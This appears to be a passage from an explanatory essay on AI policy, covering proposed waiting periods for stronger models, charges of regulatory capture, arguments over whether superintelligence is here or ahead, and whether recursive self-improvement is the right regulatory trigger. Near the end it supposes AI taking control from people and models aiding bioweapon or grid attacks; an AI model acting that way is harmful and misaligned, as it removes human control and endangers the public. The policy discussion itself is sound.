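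It would not limit the size of each step. "Much stronger" is also vague in the same way as "a heap of wheat". A company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them much stronger than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one it reviewed instead of with the model's immediate predecessor.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to protect themselves. Anthropic could afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small competitor, and its staff know best which tests its models will pass. But a wait that applied only to the strongest models would slow Anthropic and help competitors catch up. Sacks's charge is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the tests, but a weaker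 reason to have no tests.

### What "here" and "ahead" can justify

The claim that superintelligence has arrived can support regulation or complacency, and so can the claim that it has not:

| | A reason to act | A reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| It is here | The dangerous machines already exist, so regulate them now | It has arrived and nothing terrible has happened |
| It is ahead | Prevent it while people still can | Nobody can regulate something that does not exist |

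An early period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a technology is safe. A technology with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 95 per cent chance of causing none in the first year, and about a 60 per cent chance of causing none in ten years. One uneventful year would therefore reveal very little about whether the risk was 5 per cent or zero.

Laws and treaties can ban something before it exists. In 1967 countries agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, though nobody had yet stationed any there, and many have banned the cloning of human babies without waiting for the first one. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the case for waiting in its subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The subtitle is partly right, because people find it much harder to define a thing precisely if they have never seen one,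 whereas anyone can recognise a warhead or a baby.

The argument for waiting also depends on how long it takes to make a law. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years later. Someone who thinks superintelligence is four years away and expects a similar delay should want lawmakers to start now, while someone who expects it in forty years can reasonably wait for better evidence.

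Acting too early also has drawbacks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that a ban would forgo medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would also give up useful AI, but they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies that loss. People who disagree about that risk, or about how much good the lost research would do, will favour different policies even if they agree on the date.

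Trump uses the word "superintelligence" to support a race. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it "sound fake", and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His usage covers all AI, including spam filters, so it doesn't help decide whether the threshold has been passed. But talking about superintelligence as a race to be won suggests that somebody will reach it whatever governments do, which makes a joint agreement to stop look pointless.

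### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this kind of talk serves the people who use it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) calls the forecasts of executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions". He argues that they warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the machines that might cause it, and so present themselves as the reluctant guardians everyone else needs. In his view, that role requires enormous investment, little regulation and control by a few people.

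O'Sullivan also argues that the debate draws attention away from people AI is harming now, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but applied its strongest requirements to large models above certain computation thresholds.

The argument about motives explains why a company might exaggerate, but it cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Some warnings also come from people who don't profit from them. Scher and colleagues want to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and if governments adopted their treaty, the executives O'Sullivan describes would lose the most. Some of the companies' own employees have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

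His criticism is stronger against claims that superintelligence is inevitable than against warnings that it is dangerous. People who want to prohibit superintelligence have to believe it can be prevented, while an executive who calls it inevitable has an excuse for building it first. The claim that present-day workers lose protection because lawmakers worry about superintelligence needs evidence. Congress has done little about either issue, and some rules, such as access for outside inspectors, could help with both.

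### Is an intelligence explosion the right trigger?

Amodei's wait and Casar's "skinny bill" would both target recursive self-improvement instead of superintelligence itself. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to "pace the frontier" to prevent a runaway. He is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

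He published one side of it on his own blog in September. The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued there that an explosion was not imminent, for four reasons:

- AI could automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress would need exponentially more money and computation.
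- There was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an explosion unlikely. They find that progress has accelerated but each further step takes more resources. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

The disagreement is over the ratio between how much harder each advance becomes and how much AI speeds up research. A fairly small difference in the speed-up can determine whether progress slows down or runs away. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes the next doubling twice as hard. If each doubling also makes research 1.6 times as fast, the next one takes 2/1.6, or 1.25, times as long. Doublings that begin at 12 months then take 15, about 19 and so on, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead makes research 2.5 times as fast, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so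 on, and infinitely many would fit into five years.

METR's November report, which attributes perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, weakens the last of Naam's reasons. Smith cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data. Even if the estimate is right, one period of faster progress cannot show whether the next doubling will be harder or easier than the last.

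The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to be easier. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because people can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. The comparison is reasonable for small experiments, which a program can score within hours. It is less convincing for choosing which expensive training runs to attempt, because a company can afford only a few and each takes a long time.

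Smith's doubt does not depend on who is right about this. A model that has never improved itself could still help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and a rule that applied only to self-improvement would not cover that model. Smith had already argued in March that AI need not surpass people at everything to take control from them. If he is right, an intelligence explosion may be the wrong event to watch for.

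People who want to control the pace of frontier AI development can answer that an intelligence explosion would leave the least time to respond. A government that discovers a model is good at hacking may have months to restrict it, but if new generations of models arrive every few weeks, the government's tests will be out of date before it finishes them. That justifies a separate rule for self-improvement, as long as it is not the only rule. To enforce it, officials would need the kind of internal data that Anthropic showed METR and has not made public.
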